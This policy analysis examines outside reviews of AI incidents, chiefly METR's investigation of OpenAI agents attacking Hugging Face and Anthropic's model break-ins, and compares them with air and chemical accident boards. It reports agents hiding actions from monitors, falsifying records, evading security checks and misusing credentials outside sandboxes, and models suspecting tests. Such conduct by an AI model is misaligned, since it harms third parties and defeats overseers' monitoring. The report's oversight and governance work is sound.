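Reviewers should not publish some of their findings straight away. In the monitoring test, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. Publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed these flaws would have been irresponsible. OpenAI has since told the reviewers that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

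This reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the developer has fixed the flaw, so it justifies delaying publication but rarely justifies removing text permanently. A contract could set a date for publishing the removed text unless the developer shows that the flaw is still dangerous.

Victims' data needs protection for longer, but protecting it usually means removing only a small part of a report. Reviewers can report that Claude Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of a company's data and leave out the rows themselves. Whether to name the affected company is a harder question, which that company should decide. Otherwise a developer could cite its victim's privacy to avoid its own embarrassment.

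Trade secrets cause more trouble because, as one person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, they can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. How a model was trained may explain both why it is useful and why it misbehaves. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds details of model architecture for fear that they will leak to rivals, but it generally tries to share them, after an internal check, when there is a strong enough reason.

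METR accepts that protecting trade secrets can be a legitimate reason to withhold details. In 2025, it found that the details Anthropic had removed from its risk report, including how the company trained models and filtered training data, would plausibly help competitors. METR thought publishing them would have done little or nothing for transparency or safety.

Only two of those redactions were material to METR's assessment. They concerned how Claude Opus 4 differed in capability from an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing evidence. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR details of the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1, and an estimate of the increase in effective compute (the amount of computation that went into a model, adjusted for better methods). Readers then knew what kind of evidence METR had relied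 on, although they still couldn't check the figures and METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimates.

Reviewers can sometimes report an important exchange even when the documents behind it stay private. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its models but could not publish the answers. One assumption concerned training pressure on the models' written reasoning. A model under such pressure may learn to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could publish an account of this exchange, which is probably more useful to readers than the full list of answers would have been.

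The last common reason is that the information could help someone do harm. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote after METR's November assessment. "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

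His safety argument is plausible, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider can't tell which reason was decisive. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to Scripps News, so it had more reason than usual to be careful about what METR disclosed. The reviewers have read the removed text, so they are best placed to say whether each reason fits it.

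### How a veto distorts the record

Prior approval lets a developer block a review entirely, and a redaction summary statement cannot disclose this because it would be printed in the blocked review. A developer has the most reason to block the reviews with the worst findings. Suppose that outsiders complete ten reviews, that four find serious failures, and that developers block two of those four. The public sees eight reviews, of which two (25%) report serious failures, when the true share is 40%. The published reviews together make developers look safer than they are, even if each one is accurate.

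Redactions can have the same effect within a single review if the developer removes the most damaging evidence and leaves the rest.

Some evidence suggests that developers do not use their power in this way. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR published both its original and updated reviews, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. The October review also contained criticism; thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises it as questioning Anthropic's method while agreeing that the risk was low. OpenAI let METR publish a report describing how hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked another company.

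These examples show that developers will tolerate a good deal of criticism, though a review concluding that a developer should withdraw a profitable model would be a harder test. They don't show how many reviews went unpublished. No blocked incident review seems to be publicly known, but that is to be expected whether developers have never blocked one or have blocked several and kept the reviewers quiet.

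An unused veto can also change a review, because reviewers who need a signature before they can publish may tone down a finding in advance.

Anthropic defends its right to approve reports from new evaluators on the grounds that they are inexperienced with its models. New evaluators probably do make more mistakes, and in biology a careless detail could be dangerous. But Anthropic could fact-check reports and redact dangerous details without having the power to suppress a whole report.

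### Safeguards against selective publication

The easiest safeguard is to announce each review when it begins. If readers of the eight published reviews in the example also knew that ten had started, they would know that two were missing and could work out that between two and four of the ten had found serious failures. That range, 20–40%, includes the true figure, which readers would not have inferred from the published reviews alone.

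Anthropic did something close to this in August, when it mentioned its plan for a METR review before announcing any agreement. Outsiders could therefore notice that the September agreement left out the UK AI Security Institute's incident. An announcement would be more useful if it also gave the review's questions, its expected end date and the developer's rights over publication.

Readers can't tell from an announcement alone why a review is missing. The reviewers may still be working or arguing over redactions, or the developer may have refused to let them publish. Reviewers therefore also need a contractual right to say that a developer blocked publication. METR's embedded team needs this right less, since Anthropic can't veto its publications. Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier need it most, and it is unclear whether SecureBio could tell anyone if Anthropic rejected its report.

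Even with this right, a reviewer that depends on the developer's goodwill might prefer to stay silent. The contract could prevent this by requiring the reviewer to publish a short notice on a fixed date, stating whether the review is complete, unfinished or blocked. Because the notice would be required, nobody could reasonably treat it as a hostile act. CNA reports that METR's October proposals to developers included timely publication and openness about redactions.

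Someone outside the company, most obviously a regulator, needs the full text of a blocked review, because neither an announcement nor a notice reveals what the review found. The regulator could compare the full version with the public one, question any redaction that did not fit its stated reason, and act on a dangerous finding that had to stay secret temporarily. It could also ask for the release of details about a flaw once the developer had fixed it.

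None of the agreements in the table is known to include this. Developers would worry about leaks and about giving a regulator evidence against them, and might show reviewers less as a result. The regulator would also need staff who could understand the reports. According to Arnold and Llerena, the United States has no agency equipped for this.

Until it does, a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules could read the redacted and unredacted versions and publish its own opinion of the redactions. It could not force a developer to release anything, but readers would no longer depend entirely on the reviewers who negotiated the redactions.

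## Where the time goes between an incident and a published review

### What "late" is measured against

METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack on August 26, 2026. That was 44 days after the last meaningful attack, 36 days after OpenAI said its agents were responsible, and 28 days after METR and OpenAI agreed on a review. Someone who calls the report late could be counting from any of these dates, and the choice affects who seems responsible for the delay. METR could not have shortened the first week, when OpenAI did not yet know that the intruders were its own agents.

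The date of an incident is a poor starting point for measuring a review's delay, because a developer can take months to notice the incident. The earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 dated from April. A fourth happened in January and did not become public until September 9, more than seven months later. Better monitoring, rather than a faster reviewer, could have shortened that delay.

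It would be fairer to judge lateness against a promised date, but nobody seems to have announced a publication date for any of these incident reviews. The closest thing is Anthropic's statement on July 30 that it would release the transcript of Mythos 5's attack through PyPI within a week. Anthropic announced the release in its September 9 assessment, so the transcript was 34 days late unless it had already come out in August.

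The most important date is when somebody needed the findings to make a decision, such as whether to restart testing or release a model. METR (2026) dated its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 March 12, weeks after the model's public release. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident without those weeks of public use, which had passed without a major incident. The delay therefore gave METR some useful evidence, but the review came too late to affect the release.

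That evidence was also weaker than it looked, because an early version of the same model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test in January, and nobody found out until August. METR's statement was accurate because it was about public use, but METR might have been less reassured if Anthropic had found the break-in by March.

### The Hugging Face review, day by day

METR's report includes a timeline that accounts for almost every day. It assigns each date to its main activity, although some activities overlapped.

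| Dates | Main activity | Days |
|---|---|---|
| July 21–29 | OpenAI and METR reach an agreement | 8 |
| July 29–31 | First visit, starting at 6:30 in the evening | 2 |
| August 1 | METR edits its first draft | 1 |
| August 2 | OpenAI comments, and METR sends a revision that night | 1 |
| August 3–4 | METR asks for broader data, and the two sides arrange another visit | 2 |
| August 5–6 | Second visit | 2 |
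| August 7 | METR expands the report | 1 |
| August 8–12 | OpenAI reads and redacts the draft, and collects more transcripts | 5 |
| August 13 | METR revises the report and makes a new request for data | 1 |
| August 14 | OpenAI agrees to provide most of the data | 1 |
| August 15–16 | Third visit | 2 |
| August 17–19 | METR rewrites the report | 3 |
| August 20 | OpenAI comments and redacts | 1 |
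| August 21 | METR makes the changes | 1 |
| August 22–24 | OpenAI makes its last redactions and edits | 3 |
| August 25–26 | Final wait before joint release with OpenAI's post-mortem | 2 |
| **Total** | | **36** |

The joint release came 28 days after the agreement. METR's reviewers spent six of those days, about a fifth, on site with the evidence, and seven writing and revising elsewhere. OpenAI had a draft for ten days, more than a third of the total. The two sides spent three days settling data and visits, and the last two days led up to the release.

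Reading drafts took ten days, though five of them fell on weekends. Between August 8 and 12, OpenAI also repeated METR's test of how complete the transcripts were, using a larger sample, and put together the fuller set that METR used on its third visit.

Eight days was also a short time to reach an agreement, given that the two organisations had no arrangement for investigating incidents. They already knew each other, which probably helped. The separate test of OpenAI's monitoring system began on July 21, the same day OpenAI claimed responsibility for the attack, and METR and Redwood each sent one researcher.

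### How the other reviews compare

Two other incidents led to discussion of an outside review. METR also completed two developer assessments unrelated to a break-in, which give some idea of how quickly it can publish.

| Subject | First disclosure | Outside work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 21, by OpenAI | July 29 to August 16, on site | August 26, ten days after the last visit |
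| Anthropic's four break-ins | July 30 for three, September 9 for the fourth | Agreement announced September 9, initially for eight weeks | No METR report apparent by early December |
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's testing | August 4 | No agreement known | The institute and Anthropic published their own analyses on October 23 |
| OpenAI's monitoring system (no incident) | Not applicable | July 21 to August 11 | Summary on October 22, 72 days after the work ended |
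| Anthropic's research (no incident) | Not applicable | August 12 to October 29 | November 5, seven days after the work ended |

Anthropic announced the METR agreement 41 days after its first disclosure. OpenAI's entire review took 36 days from its own first disclosure. If the eight weeks in Anthropic's agreement began on September 9, they ended on November 4, but Anthropic gave no starting date and the agreement allows extensions.

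In early November, the Indian Express still described METR's investigation of the hacking incidents as separate work. A month later, neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have said whether they had extended the agreement. Readers can't tell whether METR is still investigating or has finished a report that Anthropic is now redacting.

The UK AI Security Institute's case is further along, but it has had no outside reviewer. The institute gave its first account in early August. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, it has since added detail and decided to run future evaluations without an internet connection. Anthropic published its own analysis alongside the institute's, 80 days after the first account. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe.

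These publications fulfil Anthropic's September promise to analyse the institute's transcripts, but not its August plan for METR to review this incident as well. There may be private talks, but no agreement is public. Calling the METR review unfinished would be misleading, since it may never have begun.

### Negotiating terms and collecting evidence

With an agreement already in place, METR could have started up to eight days earlier at OpenAI. An agreement might have saved more time at Anthropic, which was talking to METR on July 30 about a review with access to all the transcripts and the ability to run the models involved. A month later, Anthropic was still "planning to work with METR".

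Negotiation took up only part of the 41 days. In August, Anthropic was also collecting transcripts for METR, and came across the January break-in while doing so. Anthropic would still have had to collect the transcripts if an agreement had been signed on the first day.

The negotiations for Anthropic's research assessment came first, so nobody was waiting for them to finish and their length mattered little. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had begun the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to speed up.

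At OpenAI, collecting the evidence caused more delay than negotiating. METR began with about 80 transcripts and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. During the first visit, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. METR spoke to about eight researchers on that visit and only about nine over the whole review, so it returned mainly for data.

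METR asked for broader data on August 3 but offered to continue without it to save time, and OpenAI accepted. Nine days later, OpenAI had collected a more complete set anyway, and METR received it on August 15.

METR published 11 days after the third visit began. If it had received the same data on July 30, and everyone had then worked at the same speed, the report would have come out around August 10, or 16 days earlier. This estimate is optimistic, because METR arrived for the third visit with tools and knowledge from the first two. Even so, the missing data probably delayed the report more than all the redactions did.

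It is less clear why OpenAI did not provide the larger set of transcripts at the start. It eventually found them by searching for the message board's address, which was already one of the search terms for its first selection. METR doesn't explain why the first search produced so few. OpenAI objected that the work would take too long, but that objection applied to METR's full request, which was broader than the set METR eventually received. OpenAI may have been overwhelmed, or it may have thought the smaller selection was good enough.

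OpenAI was also still working out what had happened while METR was on site. Its researchers were running monitors designed to find severe deception in the transcripts, and had found nothing notable so far. METR was right not to wait for this work to finish. Waiting would have avoided some revisions, but the review would have started much later and relied more on OpenAI's conclusions.

Anthropic's own investigation was much further along when it announced the METR agreement, though it had not yet studied the January break-in as deeply as the others. The public therefore heard two explanations from Anthropic before it heard any from METR.

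The volume of records made METR's review less thorough as well as slower. METR had no time to read much of the analysis from three of its 12 searches, which concerned the agents' joint projects, their team structures and their evasion of security checks. It also learned late in the investigation that one agent had given up a very large remaining budget to get information out of the scorer, and it couldn't determine how the attempt ended. More time would have produced a better report, so finishing a review quickly doesn't necessarily make it efficient.

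### Redaction, repairs and joint release

OpenAI returned redactions three times, on August 12, 20 and 24. Each time, METR had to negotiate the wording and check that the surrounding text still made sense. Without the transcripts, METR also could not confirm some details it added after leaving, including whether one agent went through with an experiment that would probably ruin its own task.

Heavy redaction doesn't always take long. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research a week after finishing the work, even though Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two sides may have discussed the cuts during the preceding 11 weeks. Removing a whole analysis is also faster than agreeing on a paraphrase for each sensitive sentence, so a developer under pressure to publish quickly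 might remove more.

At most two days at the end went to waiting for the joint release with OpenAI's post-mortem. This let readers compare the two reports immediately and let OpenAI present its own account alongside METR's findings. But if OpenAI was already aiming for August 26, it had little reason to finish its last redactions sooner. The timeline doesn't show whether it could have returned the drafts earlier.

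Unpatched flaws are a better reason to delay publication, and they may explain part of the 72 days between the end of the monitoring test and the public summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the article gives no date for the repairs. The wait was reasonable if the repairs took all ten weeks, but OpenAI needs another explanation for any time after they were finished.

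By October, the summary was also out of date. METR and Redwood had assessed the system as it stood on and before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it even during the test. The public received a general description of the system as it had been 93 days earlier.

### Victims, lawyers and the shortage of reviewers

Notifying the victims doesn't seem to have delayed Anthropic's first disclosure much. Anthropic found the three break-ins on July 24, notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published on July 30, although it still hadn't reached one of them. But it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations, and said it would work towards releasing them later. METR's report will probably have to describe several victims' systems in some detail, so consulting the victims could take longer.

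There is no public evidence that lawyers delayed any of these reviews. They may have done so without it becoming public, because a reviewer may not be free to mention legal advice and a developer can keep much of it private under legal privilege. Anthropic's planned share sale gave its lawyers more reason to examine anything it released, but without dates or documents, we can only guess whether this caused a delay.

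The evidence for a shortage of reviewers is stronger but still indirect. METR began its work on Anthropic's research on August 12, the day after the OpenAI monitoring test ended and while the Hugging Face report was still in progress. It added the four break-ins to that work in September and placed six employees inside Anthropic in October. It also tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, which Help Net Security reported on November 10.

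The research assessment overlapped with the agreement on the break-ins for 50 days. METR may have used different people for each, so the overlap doesn't prove that one delayed the other. But METR is short of researchers, and studying a model's reasoning takes much the same skills as the rest of this work. If METR is late with the Anthropic report, its workload is as plausible a reason as anything Anthropic did.

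### Which delays improved the report

In its first draft, METR said it could not draw confident conclusions because it didn't know enough about how OpenAI had chosen the data. A second visit to OpenAI gave METR time to estimate when the agents had acted, decode many of their files and begin tracing messages to their authors, but it still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

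On their third visit, the reviewers could finally see which agents had written and read the messages, and piece together how the agents' large projects had developed. They also discovered the falsified records. A report published in early August would have missed those records, and readers would have trusted the transcripts more than they should have.

The six days on site and the seven days of writing improved the report. The three days spent arranging data and visits were also worthwhile, though they might have been unnecessary if OpenAI had provided the data earlier. The other 12 days were the ten when OpenAI had a draft and the final two.

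Some of those 12 days improved the report too, because OpenAI corrected errors and confirmed that METR was missing most of the relevant transcripts. Others mainly served OpenAI, which used the same rounds to limit how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. METR received corrections and redactions together and doesn't say how long each took, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ten days went to each. In future, reviewers could ask for corrections and redactions separately and publish the date of each response.

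The biggest delay seems to have come from OpenAI's narrow first selection of data, though nobody has shown that OpenAI kept it narrow on purpose. Nothing in the timeline suggests that OpenAI was deliberately stalling, and the two extra visits suggest that it wasn't.

The useful and convenient parts of the delay are harder to separate at Anthropic. Before the agreement, the company found another break-in and replaced its original explanation with a less flattering one. It also restarted most of the work it had paused, and no outsider has yet published findings on whether it should have done so.

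### Decisions made before the findings

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. By August 31 it had resumed them, internally and with outside partners, along with most of the reinforcement learning it had paused. It had added real-time monitoring and stricter rules for partners, and kept some high-risk training environments closed. These precautions were sensible and didn't require a full explanation of the break-ins. But Anthropic's own analysis was still unfinished, and the company had not announced an agreement with METR.

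Since its July disclosure, Anthropic has also released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and two updates each to Fable and Mythos. The latest updates, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were out by November 10. If the initial eight weeks began on September 9, they would have ended about a week before that.

None of these models carried out the break-ins, and Mythos 5.2 had some outside testing, by METR, before it reached customers. Anthropic's own results are also encouraging. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 break-in, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a later set of more than 1,700 scenarios, the newest models misused credentials or files from outside their sandbox in 0.6–1.6% of cases, while Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir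 s'il s'échappe*.

The scenarios were simulated, and in 43–67% of them the four newest models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, more often than the two older models did. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether the models behaved better because of their training or because they suspected a test. METR's investigation concerns attacks on real systems, so it could help settle whether the company understands the original problem, though it would have been more useful before the new models went on sale.

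One of the OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale to the public and remained so while METR studied what it had done. The public version has cyber classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for the test. METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it was not allowed to assess this. Customers would therefore not have learned from a faster review how far they could rely on those classifiers.

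KSL reported that Anthropic planned to go public in November, so investors faced a deadline too. METR's assessment of the company's research came out in time, but its report on the four break-ins apparently did not. People buying shares might reasonably want to know how likely the company's models are to attack someone else.

In the same assessment, METR also examined Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Anyone who relied on that report had to wait more than two months for the correction.

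### Whether reviews are "often" late

The evidence is too thin to support a general claim about how often reviews are late. Outside reviews have been completed or proposed for three incidents. METR has finished one review, apparently hasn't published another, and may never have started the third. If the last two count as late and the three cases are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of late reviews runs from 9% to 99%. But the cases aren't a random sample, because all three became public within three weeks of one another and involved the same reviewer.

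Whether a review is late also depends on the standard. The Hugging Face report was fast for an investigation of about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR estimated in July that a full investigation would take weeks or months, so four months for the Anthropic break-ins wouldn't be shocking. Neither review had a promised publication date, so neither has missed a deadline.

Developers have restarted tests and released models before outsiders published their findings, and no rule or known agreement required Anthropic to wait. Even a review as fast as the one at OpenAI would have come too late for a decision made in the first month.

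### Interim reports and fixed dates

A preliminary report could give the public some facts early. Although Anthropic was reporting on itself, its July disclosure is a useful test of this idea. The basic description of what the three models did has held up, but the explanation and the count of incidents have not. An interim report should therefore describe events, list the evidence examined so far and leave causes for later.

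METR could probably have published such a report after its second visit to OpenAI. It could have named the kinds of model involved, described the message board and warned that most of the relevant transcripts seemed to be missing. The report might also have included some mistakes, such as the early misreading of "PHASEONE". According to Infobae, METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's research also changed several times during the 11-week assessment. Readers would need to expect corrections, and reviewers would need permission to publish them without another long round of redaction.

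Fixed deadlines would also help if they were counted from the day a developer discloses an incident. If an interim report had been due 30 days after disclosure, the deadline for the Hugging Face attack would have been August 20, six days before the full report. For Anthropic's first three break-ins, it would have been August 29, when no agreement with METR had been announced, and Anthropic would have had to say publicly that no outsider had started work. If the 30 days were counted from the agreement with the reviewer, a developer could postpone the deadline by negotiating slowly.

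A fixed date for the final report is riskier. If METR had been required to finish within two weeks of the July 29 agreement, it would have published on August 12 with roughly 30% of the relevant activity and without knowing about the falsified transcripts. A developer that wanted a weak report could deliver the data late. Air accident investigators also work to deadlines, but they can demand evidence instead of waiting for it.

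Reviewers without that power would do better to limit the developer's time than their own. A contract could give the developer five days in total to read drafts, unless a dangerous flaw remained unpatched. At OpenAI this would have saved up to five of the ten days. The contract could also require a list of available records within a day or two of the agreement, and extend the reviewers' access by one day for each day requested data was late. METR received its fuller set of transcripts 12 days after asking for broader data, so it would have had 12 more days to study them.

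## How accident boards handle powers, evidence and deadlines

Air accident investigators work under international rules that date from 1951. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes them in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, now in its 2024 edition. The annex contains standards, which states must follow unless they formally declare that their own practices differ, and optional recommendations. Together these settle in advance most of what METR and OpenAI had to negotiate in July, including who investigates, what evidence the investigators see and what the manufacturer may do.

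### A duty to investigate

When an aircraft crashes, the country where it came down must open an investigation. It must also investigate serious incidents, such as near-collisions, involving aircraft that weigh more than 2,250 kg, even when nobody is hurt. ICAO defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and notes that accidents and serious incidents differ only in the result.

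A similar rule for AI would depend on what an agent did rather than what it knew, so investigators could start before anyone had graded the incident on METR's scale of overreach.

The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. By that standard, the UK AI Security Institute could not investigate what happened in its own test of Mythos 5.

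If the country where an accident happened doesn't investigate, the rules let the aircraft's country of registration, or failing that the country of its operator, designer or manufacturer, ask to take over the investigation. If the country that asked gets no reply within 30 days, it should investigate with whatever information it has. But asking doesn't give it a right to the wreckage, so even in aviation an uncooperative government can leave outside investigators with little evidence.

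### Control of the evidence

The investigator-in-charge has "unrestricted control" over the wreckage, the flight recorders and all other relevant material. The country where the accident happened must keep this evidence safe, and photograph or otherwise preserve anything that might disappear. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can also subpoena witnesses and documents.

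In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI chose the first transcripts itself and missed most of the relevant activity. An investigator with control of the evidence would have taken all the transcripts and chosen the search terms. OpenAI also encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. That would have been good practice under Annex 13, which requires protection against unauthorized access, but the investigator, not OpenAI, would have decided who could run the model.

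Control over evidence helps investigators only if the evidence exists. They can rely on flight recorders because another of ICAO's annexes requires aircraft to record flight data. METR's transcripts lacked exact times and some of the agents' activity, and a subpoena could not have recovered either. An AI board would therefore need a second rule, in force before any incident, specifying what developers must record when they run agents and how long they must keep the records.

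### Blame, lawsuits and protected records

The only purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, and it must be separate from any proceedings that assign blame or liability. To keep it separate, the rules restrict other uses of records such as cockpit voice recordings, witnesses' statements, private medical information, the investigators' analysis and the draft final report.

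Each country chooses an authority that can release a protected record if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. When someone wants the record for a court case, the authority must first be satisfied that the court cannot settle an important fact without it. The authority can also consider whether the record suggests gross negligence or a crime. ICAO restricts release because people who expect their words to be used against them may stop talking to investigators.

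Some of this secrecy resembles what OpenAI asked for. The public never hears the cockpit audio, and the final report quotes protected records only where they are relevant to the analysis. But the investigators decide what is relevant, whereas OpenAI set a limit of 30 passages of its agents' reasoning, regardless of how many METR needed to support its conclusions.

American law also protects companies that face lawsuits. The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) distinguishes the board's own report, which gives the probable cause and falls under this ban, from a factual report of the investigator's results. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter company's case in Washington state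 in which the court struck out the board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The other side had argued that facts from an NTSB investigation are admissible.

A developer with similar protection could help investigators without strengthening a lawsuit against itself. An injured company could still sue, but it would have to prove its claim with other evidence. That could be difficult when the developer holds almost all of the evidence, so a law for AI would need to keep the underlying transcripts available to the courts and protect only the board's conclusions.

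### The manufacturer as a party

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has roughly 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It manages this by inviting companies and other organisations to join investigations as parties and supply technical experts. Only the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, has a right to take part.

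Several rules limit the influence of a manufacturer, which has an interest in the outcome. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Parties to the investigation*, parties must provide qualified technical staff, and their representatives should not have been directly involved in the accident. The NTSB excludes lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or claimants. It limits parties to the fact-finding phase and calls participation a privilege that "confers no rights". Parties can propose findings, but the board decides the conclusions.

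International investigations work similarly. A manufacturer's experts join as advisers to their country's representative, who can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and attend meetings. In return, the representative and advisers must share all the relevant information they have, and they may not disclose the investigation's progress or findings without consent.

METR needed the same kind of help from OpenAI's researchers, but OpenAI also controlled the scope, access and redactions. The party system shows that investigators can use a company's expertise without giving it that control.

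### The door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 Max 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon, as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. The NTSB issued a preliminary report 32 days later, on February 6. The Air Current reports that preliminary information indicated the bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory.

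Boeing was a party to the investigation. On March 13, the NTSB sent it a letter reminding it to protect investigative information from public release. On June 25, Boeing held a briefing at the factory for about four dozen journalists. According to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), an executive at the briefing gave out non-public information about the accident and speculated about possible causes, in breach of the agreement Boeing had signed.

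The executive had also presented the investigation as a search for the person responsible for the work on the panel. The NTSB objected that it was looking for the probable cause, not for someone to blame, according to the Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024). The distinction mattered because if the public had seen the accident as one worker's mistake, it would have paid less attention to how Boeing ran the factory.

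The NTSB let Boeing remain a party to the investigation but cut off its access to the information it produced. The board warned Boeing's chief executive in writing that the company could lose its party status if it committed another breach. It could not fine Boeing, according to ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation*. But it could inform the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already examining whether Boeing had kept to an earlier agreement to avoid prosecution, according to Lincoln Daily News' *NTSB sanctions Boeing over release of 737 MAX investigation details*.

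Boeing apologised, and its shares rose more than 2% that morning, according to Newsday. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't see the sanction as a disaster. The board was also in an awkward position, because if it expelled Boeing it would lose the engineers who knew most about the aircraft.

On June 24, 2025, the board adopted its final report, which blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing had supplied experts to the investigation but could not block this finding. METR could not have reached a comparable finding about OpenAI because their agreement excluded OpenAI's own decisions.

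The rule that Boeing broke would be harder to apply to AI. Under a party agreement, OpenAI staff would have needed permission for their Black Hat talk, and the public might have waited months to learn about the parts of the incident that METR could not investigate. Companies also need to warn one another quickly about stolen credentials or a flaw that attackers are using. An AI board could reserve the analysis of causes for itself but let developers and victims publish technical warnings.

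### Comments on drafts, and deadlines

Before publication, investigators send a draft report to the other countries involved, which normally have 30 days to comment. ICAO also recommends that the manufacturer see the draft. If a country sends comments, the investigators must include their substance in the report or, if that country prefers, print them as an appendix. Appended comments can cover only technical points the two sides could not agree on. A manufacturer's objections may therefore appear beside the findings, but nobody can use the comment period to remove a finding. If no comments arrive in time, the investigators publish the report without them.

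This is slower than what happened at OpenAI. The usual comment period alone is longer than the 28 days between METR's agreement and its published report. The main time limits in Annex 13 are these:

| Step | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report to ICAO and the countries involved | 30 days after the accident | Standard, mostly for aircraft over 2,250 kg |
| Public preliminary report on a high-profile accident | 30 days after the accident | Recommendation |
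| Comments on the draft final report | 30 days, or 60 on request | Standard |
| Public final report | 12 months, "if possible" | Standard |
| Public progress statement, if the report is late | Every anniversary of the accident | Standard |
| Reply to a safety recommendation | 90 days | Standard |

A country can mark the compulsory 30-day preliminary report as confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the deadline doesn't guarantee early public information, though people often quote it as if it did. A public version is only recommended, and should contain established facts and a description of progress. Investigators can leave the cause for later. If Anthropic had done the same, it would not have given the July explanation that it had to revise.

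The words "if possible" and the rule about anniversaries show that ICAO expects some reports to miss its 12-month target. The final report on the door plug took more than 17 months, although the aircraft landed safely and the investigators could examine it. The US Chemical Safety Board, which works outside these rules, took 15 months to report on a furnace explosion at a Shell plant in June 2025. Its July 2026 report on a warehouse fire in Georgia came at least 18 months after the fire. These three prominent cases show that legal powers and experienced staff don't guarantee a report within a year, though they can't show how often boards take longer.

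By accident boards' standards, METR's report on Hugging Face was very fast, and its investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins isn't yet late. But a year is a long time in AI. A developer can release several new models in a few months, while an aircraft type may fly for decades. The more useful rule for AI is that investigators must recommend any urgent action without waiting for the final report.

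Deadlines in Annex 13 run from the date of the accident, which makes sense when people notice a crash right away. An AI board would have to count its deadlines from the day the developer discovered the incident, and developers would need a separate duty to report it promptly.

### The Chemical Safety Board and its budget

The Chemical Safety Board investigates major chemical accidents in the United States. Congress made it independent, and it does not regulate the companies it investigates or issue citations, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026). According to TribLive, it has just over 40 employees, and in earlier years it built up a long backlog of investigations.

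The Chemical Safety Board has also been under threat of closure for much of its recent history. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed to end its funding and expected it to begin closing that fiscal year, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). Congress refused, and in January 2026 the House voted 397–28 and the Senate 82–15 for spending bills that included $14 million for the board, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

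That May, a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 900,000 gallons of hot, caustic liquid, killing 11 workers. OPB (2026) reports that the board opened an investigation while the president's budget proposed to eliminate it. This was his sixth attempt to eliminate the board since 2017. A House subcommittee approved about $8.2 million for the following year, a cut of more than 41%, according to Safety+Health. Congress then postponed the decision with a stopgap law that funds federal agencies, presumably including the board, until December 11, 2026.

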